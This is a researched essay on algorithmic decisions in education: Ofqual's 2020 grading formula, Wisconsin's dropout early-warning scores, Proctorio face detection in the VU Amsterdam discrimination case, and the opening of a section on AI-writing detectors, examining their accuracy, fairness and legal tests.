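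In subjects with large classes, the true accuracy in 2020 was probably lower than in the test, because Ofqual's test ranked students by their real 2019 marks, a better ranking than any teacher could have supplied. But the test also applied the formula to small classes that would keep their teachers' grades in practice, which partly explains the poor figure for German. Ofqual could not test the accuracy of the 2020 teachers' grades.

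Ofqual compared eleven approaches to grading A-levels and picked one that was not the most accurate in every subject. In religious studies, the chosen approach got 56.7% of grades exactly right, compared with 58.4% for the best alternatives. The differences were small, and none of the eleven would have removed most of the errors. Ofqual also considered the effects on different groups and whether four exam boards could run the method consistently.

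Ofqual defended these figures by arguing that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, leaving out very small entries, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade, though this is less reassuring for a student who needs AAB and gets ABB. It also argued that ordinary marking is unreliable too, since two examiners can give the same script different grades, and that the formula's accuracy fell in a similar range.

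In *How bad were Ofqual's grades*, Duong, a parent who had warned about the algorithm, disputes the second argument by citing Ofqual's own estimates of the chance that a 2018 exam grade was correct: 96% in maths, 74% in economics and 61% in English language. When tested, the formula scored 61%, 64% and 66% in the same A-level subjects. So the formula compares well with marking in English but badly in maths. The comparison is also loose, because the marking figures are for scripts students had written, while the formula had to predict how students would have performed.

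Duong assumes that a quarter of the A-level grades were wrong, or about 180,000, and calls this very conservative. The estimate does look low, since 32% of predictions were wrong even in history, the subject with the best result in Ofqual's test.

Earlier research suggests that teachers' predictions are wrong about half the time, so a simple count of errors doesn't favour their grades. The stronger argument for their grades is that teachers mostly err upwards, whereas the formula put some students too high and others too low. Ofqual had written that giving many students too low a grade "would have far more significant consequences" than giving them too high a one. It still aimed for the usual totals of each grade, partly because the ministerial direction required it to.

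### Fair to groups, wrong for individuals

Ofqual checked whether the gaps between groups of students had changed since 2018 and 2019, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. For example, the gap at A or above between students eligible for free school meals and other students was 6.7 points in 2018, 6.1 in 2019 and 7.1 in 2020. The eligible students' GCSE results had also fallen slightly in 2020.

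Noden and colleagues instead examined whether some groups were more likely to end up three or more grades below their teachers' assessments. For a student at a typical school, they estimated the risk at 15.7% for white girls, 14.5% for white boys, 17% for Asian girls and 15.6% for Asian boys. After accounting for school and subject, they found no evidence that the risk was linked to family background, special educational needs or the language spoken at home.

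Ofqual staff worked on both analyses, but the published figures show no sign of a large bias against any of these groups. However, Ofqual was testing whether the process had preserved the existing gaps, which a formula built on past results will tend to do. Noden and colleagues compared students after allowing for differences between schools, so their method would not fully detect harm to a whole school. They also lacked background data for more than 40% of students at fee-paying schools and sixth-form colleges.

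Even if the findings are entirely right, many students could still have received the wrong grade. For example, if two groups of 1,000 students each include 150 whose grades are one too high and 150 whose grades are one too low, both groups' averages and the gap between them are correct, but 600 students have the wrong grade. The formula was prone to this kind of error because it fixed the number of As in each class. If a teacher ranked two students in the wrong order at a grade boundary, one gained a grade and the other lost one, while the school's results still matched the prediction.

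An equalities analysis would not detect the chemist's problem either. She lost her A* because of earlier students' results at her school, and students like her may be spread across every ethnic group and both sexes.

### The legal tests

Ofqual's *Grading GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2021* lists its statutory objectives, which include maintaining standards, ensuring that qualifications give a reliable indication of knowledge, skills and understanding, and promoting public confidence in them. The 2020 scheme maintained standards fairly well. The share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points, mostly because of small classes and some deliberate leniency.

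The second objective is harder to reconcile with the formula. Two students who knew the same amount of chemistry could get different grades because their schools had different past results. Ofqual could fairly reply that, without exams, a school's record was among the best evidence of how a class as a whole would have done, but grades are awarded to individual students. The scheme plainly failed to win public confidence.

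Equality law offered students limited help. The Equality Act 2010 does not treat poverty, or attendance at a school with weak results, as a protected characteristic. A student might have argued that the formula indirectly discriminated against an ethnic group overrepresented at schools with weak results. She would have needed evidence that the formula disadvantaged the group, and Ofqual's analyses suggested that it did not. Ofqual could also have tried to justify the formula as a way of holding all schools to one standard.

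Ofqual considered adjusting grades by group to correct for any bias in teachers' judgements. It decided against this because it could not tell which schools were biased or by how much. The adjustment would also have moved some students above others because of characteristics such as ethnicity or gender, which would have raised legal problems.

The grades also raised a question under the GDPR, which applied in the UK in 2020 and restricted solely automated decisions. Teachers ranked the students, heads of schools signed off the rankings, and officials designed the formula. But a teacher who put a student first had no say in whether first place earned an A* or a C, and nobody reviewed individual cases before the grades went out. The grading decision was therefore arguably automated, even though the ranking was not. The restriction has exceptions for decisions that the law authorises with suitable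 safeguards, so a court would probably have looked closely at the appeals process. The calculated grades stood for only four days, leaving little time for a court to rule.

### Consistency against accuracy

The best argument for the scheme is fairness between schools. Teachers had no shared training in how to set these grades, and some schools were more generous than others. If everyone received their teachers' grades, a student at a strict school would lose out to an equally good student at a lenient one. Exam boards adjust coursework marks every year for the same reason. Ofqual also considered students in the years before and after, who would compete with the class of 2020 for jobs and university places, and universities, which plan around stable results.

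These are real interests, and critics of the algorithm sometimes passed over them. But the formula achieved consistency for schools and years in a way that harmed individual students. A student could accept that her school should get about as many top grades as usual and still object that nobody had assessed her. Duong accepts that there was a trade-off between limiting grade inflation and avoiding injustice. He objects that the government and Ofqual insisted on one extreme without a proper safety net, and published the accuracy figures only on results day, when it was too late to debate them.

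Ofqual had consulted widely. It received over 12,500 responses to its first consultation, and 89% of respondents to a later one agreed with its aims. But it is easy to agree that students should get the grades they would most likely have achieved. Respondents might have answered differently if Ofqual had told them that the formula would fail to predict the exact grade in French half the time.

### The reversal

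Students received their calculated grades on Thursday 13 August. By Monday 17 August, Ofqual had told the exam boards to give each student the higher of the calculated grade and the teachers' grade. The decision eliminated nearly all the complaints about lowered grades, but the national totals were no longer stable. Since no final grade could be below the teachers' grade, at least 37.7% of A-levels were graded A or above.

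Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, found that teachers' grades were on average about half a grade higher than those of earlier years, at both GCSE and A-level. The relationships between grades and students' backgrounds mostly stayed the same. Boys' lead over girls at A-level shrank, grades rose slightly more at fee-paying schools than elsewhere, and students at schools in the most deprived areas caught up a little. Differences between subjects were more noticeable, and grades rose most in subjects with a lot of coursework. Ofqual said in December 2020 that it would have to even out the differences in generosity between subjects the following year.

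The reversal also brought back some of the unfairness between schools that the formula was meant to prevent. Ofqual's guidance had explained how schools could check their grades against past results, and according to Duong, some teachers had kept their grades close to those results. Their students now had to compete with students from more generous schools, and Duong doubted that they could appeal.

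## Wisconsin's dropout prediction system

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) scored children for more than a decade. The state's own findings about the system's errors became public only after a journalist requested the records.

The state education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. Each year it scored students aged roughly 11 to 15 from 0 to 100 on their chance of graduating from high school on time, meaning within four years. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the main users were high school counsellors deciding which new ninth-graders to look at first. About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate on time, one of the highest rates in the country. But in 2019–20 the rate was over 94% for White students and 75% for Black students, and the state wanted DEWS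 to help close that gap. Schools received the scores without the funding from a $20 million grant programme, which had been rejected before DEWS was introduced.

### From school records to a label

The model used more than 40 pieces of information. Some described the student, including attendance, test scores, suspensions, changes of school, disability, race, gender, and whether the family's income was low enough for free or cheaper school lunches. Others described the student's year group, such as average test scores and the share of students who were not White. The software tried dozens of prediction methods and kept the one that performed best, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's guide to the code. It was trained on data from earlier students who had already reached graduation age, so the model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 relied on data from students who had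 been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

Despite its name, DEWS predicted whether students would graduate on time. It counted a student who needed a fifth year to finish the same as one who left school at 16, so a student it correctly flagged might still have earned a diploma.

School staff saw each student's score with a colour-coded label for low, moderate or high risk. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's staff guide, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, explains how the labels were assigned. Each score had a margin of error, usually about 3 points. A student was high risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. With a margin of 3, students scoring below 75.5 were labelled high risk. About 11% of students were labelled high risk each year,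 and 6% moderate risk. The state advised schools to start with the high-risk students but did not require it, and schools could set a different threshold.

Staff could easily have missed that race affected the scores. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's fact sheet, *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, lists attendance, discipline, moves between schools and test results as inputs, and mentions neither race nor income. The longer guide refers to "student demographic attributes" without naming them.

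### Twenty-five false alarms for one dropout

The designers of DEWS said they were willing to accept 25 false alarms for every dropout they found. If that means a missed dropout is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off rule given earlier for the reading tool sets the flagging threshold at a risk of 1/(1 + 25), or about 4%, so a school would flag every student whose chance of graduating on time was below about 96%. Among 26 students at exactly the threshold risk, a school can expect one non-graduate and 25 false alarms.

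The actual threshold was 78.5%, which implies a much lower ratio. Taken at face value, a score of 78.5 means a 21.5% risk, or about 3.7 false alarms per dropout (78.5/21.5). But the scores were too low, so the real risk near the threshold was smaller. In the moderate band, which lies on both sides of the threshold, 83% of students graduated on time, giving a ratio of roughly five to one (83/17).

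The designers might instead have meant 25 false alarms per dropout across all flagged students. The table applies Perdomo and colleagues' reported rates to 1,000 typical students.

| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 932 | 68 |

The high-risk label produced 77 false alarms for 33 non-graduates, or 2.3 false alarms per non-graduate. Flagging every student in the state would have produced about 14 per non-graduate, so an overall limit of 25 to one would never have stopped a school from flagging anyone.

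On either reading, the stated ratio does not appear to have set the threshold. *Of Needles and Haystacks* (Knowles, 2015) describes choosing between models with a measure based on the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the dropouts a model catches against its false alarms at every possible cut-off. The usual summary of that curve is the chance that the model ranks a random graduate above a random non-graduate, and it doesn't depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. DEWS scored 0.80 on this summary, where 0.5 would be guesswork. According to Perdomo and colleagues, the department then picked a threshold of 78.5 to get a suitable number of students in each risk category.

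There is a reasonable case for this approach. A counsellor with time for 20 students gains little from a list of 100, and a 4% threshold would have flagged many students in the low-risk group, where the average risk was 3%. But it meant that the value embedded in DEWS was the five-to-one ratio implied by its threshold, and the designers' willingness to accept 25 false alarms had little practical effect.

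### Two kinds of unfairness

The journalist Todd Feathers filed two public records requests with the department about DEWS. In *WI DPI and Midwest REL DEWS study* (Feathers, 2023), he asked for research on how middle-school principals saw the system. His other request, *Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)* (MuckRock), produced internal documents about it. In April 2023, his investigation in The Markup, a technology news site, revealed two analyses that the state had carried out in 2021.

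The first was a validation test. DEWS was right 97% of the time when it predicted that a student would graduate on time, and wrong 74% of the time when it predicted that a student would not. The table gives almost the same results if moderate-risk students count as flagged. Of the 830 low-risk students, 805 graduated (97%), as did 127 of the 170 others (75%). The false positive rate, which is the share of graduates who were flagged, was much lower at 14% (127 of 932).

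Neither headline figure is a good guide to the quality of the predictions. Predicting that every student will graduate would be right 93% of the time, so 97% is a modest improvement. Flags that are wrong three times out of four can still be informative. A quarter of the flagged students in the table did not graduate on time, compared with 3% of the rest. The system flagged 43 of the 68 students who did not graduate on time, which agrees with the department's claim to find "over 6 in 10".

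The second analysis, which looked at equity, found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. The Markup described this rate as how often students whom DEWS expected not to graduate on time did so after all, which would be the share of flags that were wrong. The numbers make more sense as false positive rates, the share of eventual graduates whom DEWS had flagged. Perdomo and colleagues found that non-White students graduated less often than White students with the same score, so flags on non-White students should have been right more often. But a large gap in false positive rates would be expected when one group graduates at 94% and another at 75%. For example, DEWS might have flagged 50% of the Black students who went on to graduate and 8% of the White ones. Perdomo and colleagues grouped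 all non-White students together and studied several years of data, so their results make this reading likely but don't prove it.

Their finding also suggests that the scores were unfair in another way. Among students whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80%, White students scored around 35 and non-White students around 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach the White students first, although both groups needed help equally. DEWS also ranked students with disabilities and students from poorer families as less urgent than other students at equal risk. The department told schools that a student with a score of 60 resembled past students who had graduated 60% of the time, but the true figure for White students with that score was well above 80%.

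DEWS both flagged too many Black students and put non-White students too far down its risk list. These complaints are compatible because the first compares students who went on to graduate, while the second compares students at equal risk. Correcting the ranking would have produced more false alarms, since accurate scores would have moved more non-White students into the high-risk group, including many who would have graduated anyway. As with the reading groups, the ranking matters more if a flag brings extra help, and the false alarms matter more if it mainly lowers teachers' expectations.

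### Whether the label helped

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just above and just below a cut-off, as suggested earlier for the reading tool. Comparing the graduation rates of all high-risk students and everyone else wouldn't isolate the label's effect, because high-risk students were less likely to graduate in the first place. A student whose score plus margin came to 78.4 was labeled high risk and one at 78.6 moderate risk, but which student got which label was more or less chance. If students just below the cut-off graduated more often than those just above it, the label is the likely reason.

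The researchers studied the 1,888 students who scored within one point of the threshold, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year. They fitted a straight line to the graduation results on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the threshold. They also checked that students on the two sides were similar in attendance, race and family income, and that scores did not bunch up on one side, which could have meant someone was manipulating them.

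The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 12), so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm. The estimated effect of being labeled moderate rather than low risk was about 2 points (−3 to 7).

An increase of 5 points would be impressive, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But when the researchers included students within two points of the line, the estimate fell to 2.4, and the interval still included zero. They consider the results similar, but a drop by half is a reason not to rely on the figure of 5. The study was also too small to reliably detect a benefit of 2 or 3 points, which could still be worthwhile for a system that runs on data the state already collects. It compares only high risk with moderate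 risk, so a school that gave both groups the same effective help would show no jump.

Perdomo and colleagues have changed how they describe this result. Their first draft, from April 2023, said there was no evidence that DEWS had improved graduation rates, and the press quoted that claim. The September revision says that DEWS "may have caused a single-digit percentage increase", though the data can't reliably rule out that it had no benefit. The revised wording is better because readers can easily take "no evidence of an effect" to mean that the researchers had shown there was none. Perdomo and colleagues published the paper at a conference on algorithmic fairness in 2025.

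In The Markup's *We're Not Living a “Predicted” Life* (2023), two Black students from Wisconsin who took part in the reporting describe the "high risk" label as discouraging. They write that it targets students of color and does nothing to motivate those who are struggling. The threshold study is too imprecise to show whether they are right about the label's effects. It estimated a gain of about 2 points for non-White students near the threshold, with an interval from −7 to 11, which is consistent with either substantial harm or substantial benefit.

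### Scoring schools instead of children

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether anyone needed individual scores. They trained two new models on the same set of about 160,000 students. One used all the available data, and the other used only facts about the student's school and district, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes. They tested both models on about 40,000 other students and looked at the 11% whom each model rated most at risk.

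| | Individual model | School and district model |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores, relative to the state mean | 1.1 standard deviations below | 0.7 standard deviations below |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

The individual model was better at finding future non-graduates, but the researchers argue that this makes no difference to the number of extra graduates. If some form of help raised any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless the chance was already above 95%, then helping 11% of the roughly 65,000 Wisconsin students in a grade, or about 7,150 students, would produce around 360 more graduates whichever model was used to pick them.

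The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone gains the same 5 points. The group picked by the individual model includes about 2,790 students who would not graduate on time without help, and the group picked by school includes about 2,290. If the help instead enabled one in eight of these students to graduate on time, the gain would be roughly 350 graduates in the first group and 290 in the second. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that picking students by school might produce the larger gain, because those students have better attendance and test scores, so they are closer to graduating and may respond better to help. Nobody has tested which of these assumptions is correct.

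The school-level method works as well as it does because Wisconsin is so segregated. Most students at the same school have similar predicted chances of graduating, even when the model uses their individual records. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the students who leave without a diploma. Over two-thirds of the students at those schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would work in a place as different as New York City.

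The school model's main weakness is that it overlooks struggling students at good schools. In the test, about 10% of students were outside its high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues argue that counsellors are more likely to notice these students because their schools have more resources and fewer students in difficulty. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

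A list of schools also makes different remedies possible. A counsellor with a list of students can arrange tutoring but can't reduce class sizes or repair a building. If the problem lies mainly in a handful of underfunded schools, labelling individual students makes it look like a problem with the students.

### Race as an input

Federal law restricts how a state can use a student's race. The Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause binds state agencies, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Under both, a government that treats individuals differently because of race must show that the different treatment is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court applied that standard strictly in June 2023, when it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

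DEWS was easier to challenge than a system that merely had unequal effects. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, individuals have not been able to sue under Title VI over disparate impact alone. But DEWS used race as an explicit input, so two students with otherwise identical records could get different scores because one was Black and the other White. The Black student might have had a complaint about stigma, and the White student about missing out on help.

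Preventing dropouts could well qualify as a compelling interest. García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* describes how doubts about whether DEWS worked alarmed Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Cody Venzke of the ACLU sees a potential civil rights violation if the label stigmatises students without a demonstrable benefit to offset the harm. The state has to justify its use of race, so their argument does not require proof that DEWS failed. An interval from −2 to 12 is weak support for that use.

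The state defended its use of demographic information on the grounds of accuracy. Its guide for staff says that this information ensures "a student is compared to the most similar group of students possible". The guide also describes the score as a starting point, which schools should combine with what they know about each child. Doing so reduces the weight of any single input, but race could still affect whose name a counsellor saw first.

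The first point is weaker than it sounds. When Perdomo and colleagues added individual information to their school-level model one category at a time, attendance helped most, followed by test scores. Race appears ninth of the twelve categories in their chart, which seems to run from most to least useful. All the individual information together reduced the squared error by only about 10%. If race adds so little to a model that already includes school-level information, the state would have had trouble showing that it needed to use race.

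Deleting race from the model would probably have changed the state's legal position more than the model's predictions, since a school's characteristics reveal a lot about who attends it. Deleting it might also have made the uneven scores harder to correct. Venzke recommends using aggregate data where it is sufficient, because that protects privacy as well as civil rights. The school-level model follows this advice and does not classify any individual child by race. It still includes the racial make-up of schools and districts, which the state could drop to be safer.

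### The pause, and what is known about similar systems

On 12 October 2023 the state removed the scores from its website for schools. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause while it explored tools that would "meet the current needs of school staff and the students they serve". The department did not mention race or false alarms in the letter, and it told districts to keep using local data to prevent dropouts. This leaves the decisions to school staff, whose errors are even harder to measure. In August 2026 the department still stated on its website that it was evaluating the system's future.

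Similar systems are common. In a federal survey that Perdomo and colleagues cite, 52% of respondents had some kind of early warning system by 2014–15. Many are much simpler than DEWS and track only attendance, behaviour and course results. These systems don't necessarily use race, so the legal problem may not arise, but schools still have to respond to warnings with useful help.

Two randomised trials give better evidence on that than the Wisconsin data can. The first assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states, with some 38,000 students, to adopt an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer students in those schools were chronically absent, but suspensions and the share of students with low grade averages did not improve. Schools also struggled to put the system into practice. The second trial followed 41 schools for two years and had similar results. Bowers notes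 in an OECD chapter that the trial found no significant difference in course failures or credits earned. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether more students graduated.

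## Face detection in online exams at VU Amsterdam

In Wisconsin, researchers with records on tens of thousands of students could measure unfairness between groups, but not how a score had affected any one child. A dispute at VU Amsterdam, a Dutch university, started with one student, Robin Pocornie, who is Black. She said the software that monitored her online exams often failed to detect her face. She had no way to inspect the software to find out why.

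### What the software looks for

Exam-monitoring software, also called online proctoring, replaces the invigilator in an exam hall. *From data subjects to data suspects*, a survey of European legal decisions by Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues, describes three kinds. In live monitoring, a person watches students through their webcams. In recorded monitoring, the software stores video, sound and screen activity for someone to check later. In automated monitoring, algorithms look for signs of cheating, such as eye movements, voices or a second person in the room, and either flag them for a human or end the exam.

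VU used Proctorio, an automated program. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Court sides with University of Amsterdam on use of surveillance software*, it monitors students through the webcam, microphone and browser and tracks their mouse and keyboard, and an invigilator can review whatever it flags. Before seeing the questions, VU's students also had to pass a webcam check, in which an algorithm determined whether anyone was there.

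The online exams at VU Amsterdam used face detection, which checks only whether an image contains a face. Face recognition identifies whose face it is, usually by comparing it with a stored picture. Press reports on the case often confused the two. Face detection can't distinguish a student from a friend who sits the exam for her, but it can lock her out if it fails to detect her face.

These checks assume a candidate with a face the camera can detect, good lighting and a quiet room to herself. Giannopoulou and colleagues list students who may not fit, including those who use screen readers or dictation software, those caring for someone who may need them mid-exam, and those without a reliable connection or a room of their own. Locking out anyone the camera can't find also leaves the student to deal with the system's errors. A designer could instead let the student start and have a person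 check the recording, which would shift that burden to the reviewer.

### The complaint

Pocornie was studying for a master's degree in bioinformatics in 2020–21, when VU held most of its exams online. She said that the software repeatedly displayed "face not found" or "room too dark", and that it sometimes removed her from an exam and she had to log in again. It worked when she pointed a lamp at her face. In an account on the website of the chemicals company BASF, she recalls that it took months to find the right university office to complain to.

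VU replied that it could not establish an "objective link" between her skin colour and the software's performance. It had asked Proctorio, which denied any discrimination and cited an outside study that it would not publish. VU also said that other students had trouble logging in and that an unstable internet connection was a better explanation.

On 15 July 2022, Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that rules on discrimination complaints. NL Times (2022) reported that the Racism and Technology Center, a campaign group that supported her, feared that thousands of students might have had the same problem. In a written answer published that September by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the education minister passed on VU's assurance that it had examined her complaint with great care.

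### Who had to prove what

People who bring a legal claim normally have to prove it. EU equality law relaxes this rule because the other side often holds the evidence. *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, a Dutch law article, explains that the claimant first has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then show that there was none. The EU's Court of Justice has held that equality law gives claimants no right to see the other side's data, but that a court must consider a refusal to disclose it.

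Pocornie claimed indirect discrimination because every student had to pass the same webcam check, but the check might work less well for people with darker skin. She needed to show that the software had put her at a disadvantage and that race was a plausible reason. VU accepted that the software had sometimes inconvenienced her. Because she couldn't examine the software, the Institute let her rely on general research showing that face detection tends to perform worse on darker skin.

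In December 2022 the Institute decided that these facts were enough for a presumption of discrimination. According to its press release, republished by PONT Data&Privacy as *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), no one had previously established such a presumption in a complaint about an algorithm. Pocornie did not have to explain how the algorithm worked, or prove that it failed more often for VU's Black students than for others.

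The burden of proof then moved to VU, whose evidence so far was inadequate. Nobody could check Proctorio's unpublished study, and VU's login data did not properly compare Pocornie with other students. Erasmus Magazine noted that the other students' average login times were missing. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to produce better evidence.

VU could defend itself by showing that skin colour had not caused her problems, or by arguing that the disadvantage was justified. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report that the Institute commissioned, that a justification requires a legitimate aim and a means that is suitable, proportionate and no more intrusive than necessary. VU won on the first defence, so it did not have to show that the need to prevent fraud justified the disadvantage.

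How strong the rebuttal must be also matters. According to the Dutch article, which deals with employers, lawyers generally agree that the defendant only has to cast serious doubt on the presumption. That is much easier than proving an algorithm unbiased, which helps explain how discrimination could be plausible in December and unproven the following October.

### What the login data could show

VU then supplied a fuller comparison with other students, and in its final decision on 17 October 2023 the Institute accepted that Pocornie had not had more problems than they had. In one exam she had taken longer to get through the checks and had to restart. The Institute attributed this to causes "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023).

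One of VU's professors wrote the statistical report, according to the *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) from Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. The group analysed the report for the Racism and Technology Center and argued that it did not prove the software free of discrimination. The professor's position at VU is a reason to check the figures, but hardly a reason to reject them. A bigger problem is that one student's logins provide very little evidence about the software.

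Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software fails at 10% of logins by light-skinned students and 20% of logins by dark-skinned students. Over eight exams, about half of the dark-skinned students would have at most one failure, while 19% of the light-skinned students would have two or more. A dark-skinned student's record could easily look ordinary even though each login was twice as likely to fail as a light-skinned student's.

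Login data may also miss what students do to avoid problems with face detection. A student who has learned to shine a lamp in her face might log in as quickly as everyone else. After the ruling, Pocornie said that she had needed a light in her face, unlike her white fellow students.

In the Institute's defence, reasoning from the group to the individual is just as hard. Weerts points out that accuracy measured across a group doesn't settle any single case. A student with dark skin can also lose her connection because of bad wifi. The Institute had to decide whether VU had discriminated against Pocornie, so her own logins were relevant.

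Jansen Reventlow (2023), in *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, accuses the Institute of taking a company's word over the experience of a Black woman. This is a little unfair to the finding about her logins, which relied on VU's data. The criticism is stronger where the Institute excused VU for not testing the software before using it. The Institute accepted that VU had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on what Proctorio told it. A university that buys such software now would struggle to use the same excuse, because the research on face detection is widely known.

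### The finding against the university

The Institute ruled against VU on its handling of the complaint. *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*, in the university's independent newspaper Ad Valvas, reports that VU took seven months to deal with the complaint and that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. According to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023), the student ombudsman declined to take up the complaint and should have sent Pocornie to the right office. This handling is hard to reconcile with the "great care" that VU had described to the minister.

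VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) states more mildly that the university did not handle the complaint "with sufficient care". VU apologised and promised to review its complaint procedures. It was not legally required to do either, because the Institute's rulings are not binding and the Institute cannot impose fines or award damages.

### What is still unknown about Proctorio

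The Institute judged only Pocornie's case but said that the software "may lead to discrimination in other situations". A few days earlier, the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws had published an output test that used a database of face images. In the test, Proctorio's detection worked significantly worse on Black faces, and three academics who saw the results agreed, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023). In an earlier test, covered in VICE's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*, a student researcher found that the detection model she linked to Proctorio missed Black faces more than half the time.

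Proctorio objected that none of RTL's images came from a webcam. This is a fair reason to doubt that the gap would be the same size in a real exam, but it doesn't explain why there was a gap at all, unless the pictures of Black people were also of poorer quality. Proctorio could have answered more convincingly by releasing its own audit, but refused to show the audit to RTL.

A better test would recruit volunteers with different skin tones, have them log in on ordinary laptops in ordinary rooms, and publish the failure rate for each group. VU could not easily calculate these rates from its logs, since universities seldom record skin colour and the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity. *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026) concludes that such measurements can form part of a discrimination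 assessment but can't prove discrimination by themselves, so even a clear gap between groups would not settle the legal question.

### Valid exams, privacy and equal access

Universities are right to supervise exams, because cheating devalues everyone's degree and puts honest students at a disadvantage. During the lockdowns, they could not use exam halls. But monitoring protects degrees and honest students only if it works. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues describe their experiment with 30 students at the University of Twente. They told six students to cheat and five to act nervously but answer honestly. The software flagged none of the six who cheated.

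With only six cheaters in the experiment, a system that catches a third of cheats would still miss all of them about 9% of the time. The participants were on a computer science programme, so they may have been unusually good at getting round software. Monitoring might deter cheating even if it rarely detects it, but the experiment couldn't measure this because the cheaters were told to cheat.

Students have to allow a camera and microphone in their homes, which also creates a security risk. For many months, a flaw in Proctorio could have let hackers use students' webcams, according to Ad Valvas' *Students exposed to cybercriminals during online exams*, though it is unclear whether anyone did. The company has since fixed the flaw.

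European privacy decisions on online proctoring have gone both ways. The student council of the University of Amsterdam sued over Proctorio and lost, partly because the judges expected the students to identify an equally effective and less intrusive alternative. In Pocornie's case, equality law had shifted much of the burden of proof to the university. Denmark's data protection authority approved one university's monitoring after closely examining how it worked. The university had used recorded monitoring for a single exam, in which students all had to reach the same answer and did not have to explain their reasoning, and it kept the recordings for 21 days. Italy's authority ruled against a university whose software profiled students' behaviour and which had at first planned to keep the data for five years.

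The Danish approach seems the most sensible because it makes the kind of monitoring depend on what the particular exam needs. Room scans raise a separate problem. *Court Blocks AI-Assisted Proctoring* reports that a US judge found Cleveland State University had violated Aaron Ogletree's constitutional rights by making him show his room on camera before a test. The university had argued that such a limited scan was not a search.

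These decisions would not have solved Pocornie's problem, since software can meet every privacy rule and still fail to detect a dark-skinned face. Equal access is probably easier to reconcile with valid exams than privacy is. If detection fails, staff can spend a few minutes checking the video and let the student in. Protecting privacy means collecting less data, which may leave the university with less evidence of cheating.

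### Use since the pandemic

About 500 institutions, mostly in the United States, used Proctorio in May 2020, according to Times Higher Education's *EU lawmakers call for online exam proctoring privacy probe* (2020). Giannopoulou and colleagues surveyed staff at 38 British, Italian and Dutch institutions in 2021, and only 13% of the educators who responded had used exam monitoring. The sample is too small to generalise from, but it shows that many of these educators found other ways to hold exams.

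By late 2023, Dutch institutions were using the software mainly for special cases such as entrance exams and students on placements abroad. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Online Proctoring* allows it only for students whose programme requires them to study abroad, and the faculty has to ask the executive board first. After the ruling, VU said it would reconsider whether and how to hold remote exams.

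The practice has also continued in other places after the emergency. BCcampus' *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* (2025), a presentation from British Columbia, lists accreditation requirements, exam security and the value of qualifications as the usual reasons for using it. It also describes systems that can remove a student from an exam without human involvement. The EU's AI Act now classifies the use of AI to monitor students for cheating as high-risk.

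## AI-writing detectors and Newby v. Adelphi University

Universities can monitor exams by webcam, but not an essay that a student writes at home over two weeks. Many teachers rely instead on AI-writing detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model produced a text. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers used detectors regularly.

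### How a detector scores an essay

The simplest detectors run an essay through a language model and record how well the model predicts each word from the words before it. After "the difference was statistically", for example, "significant" is easy to predict. Language models favour likely words when they write, so these detectors treat predictable prose as a sign of AI. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when few of the words are surprising.

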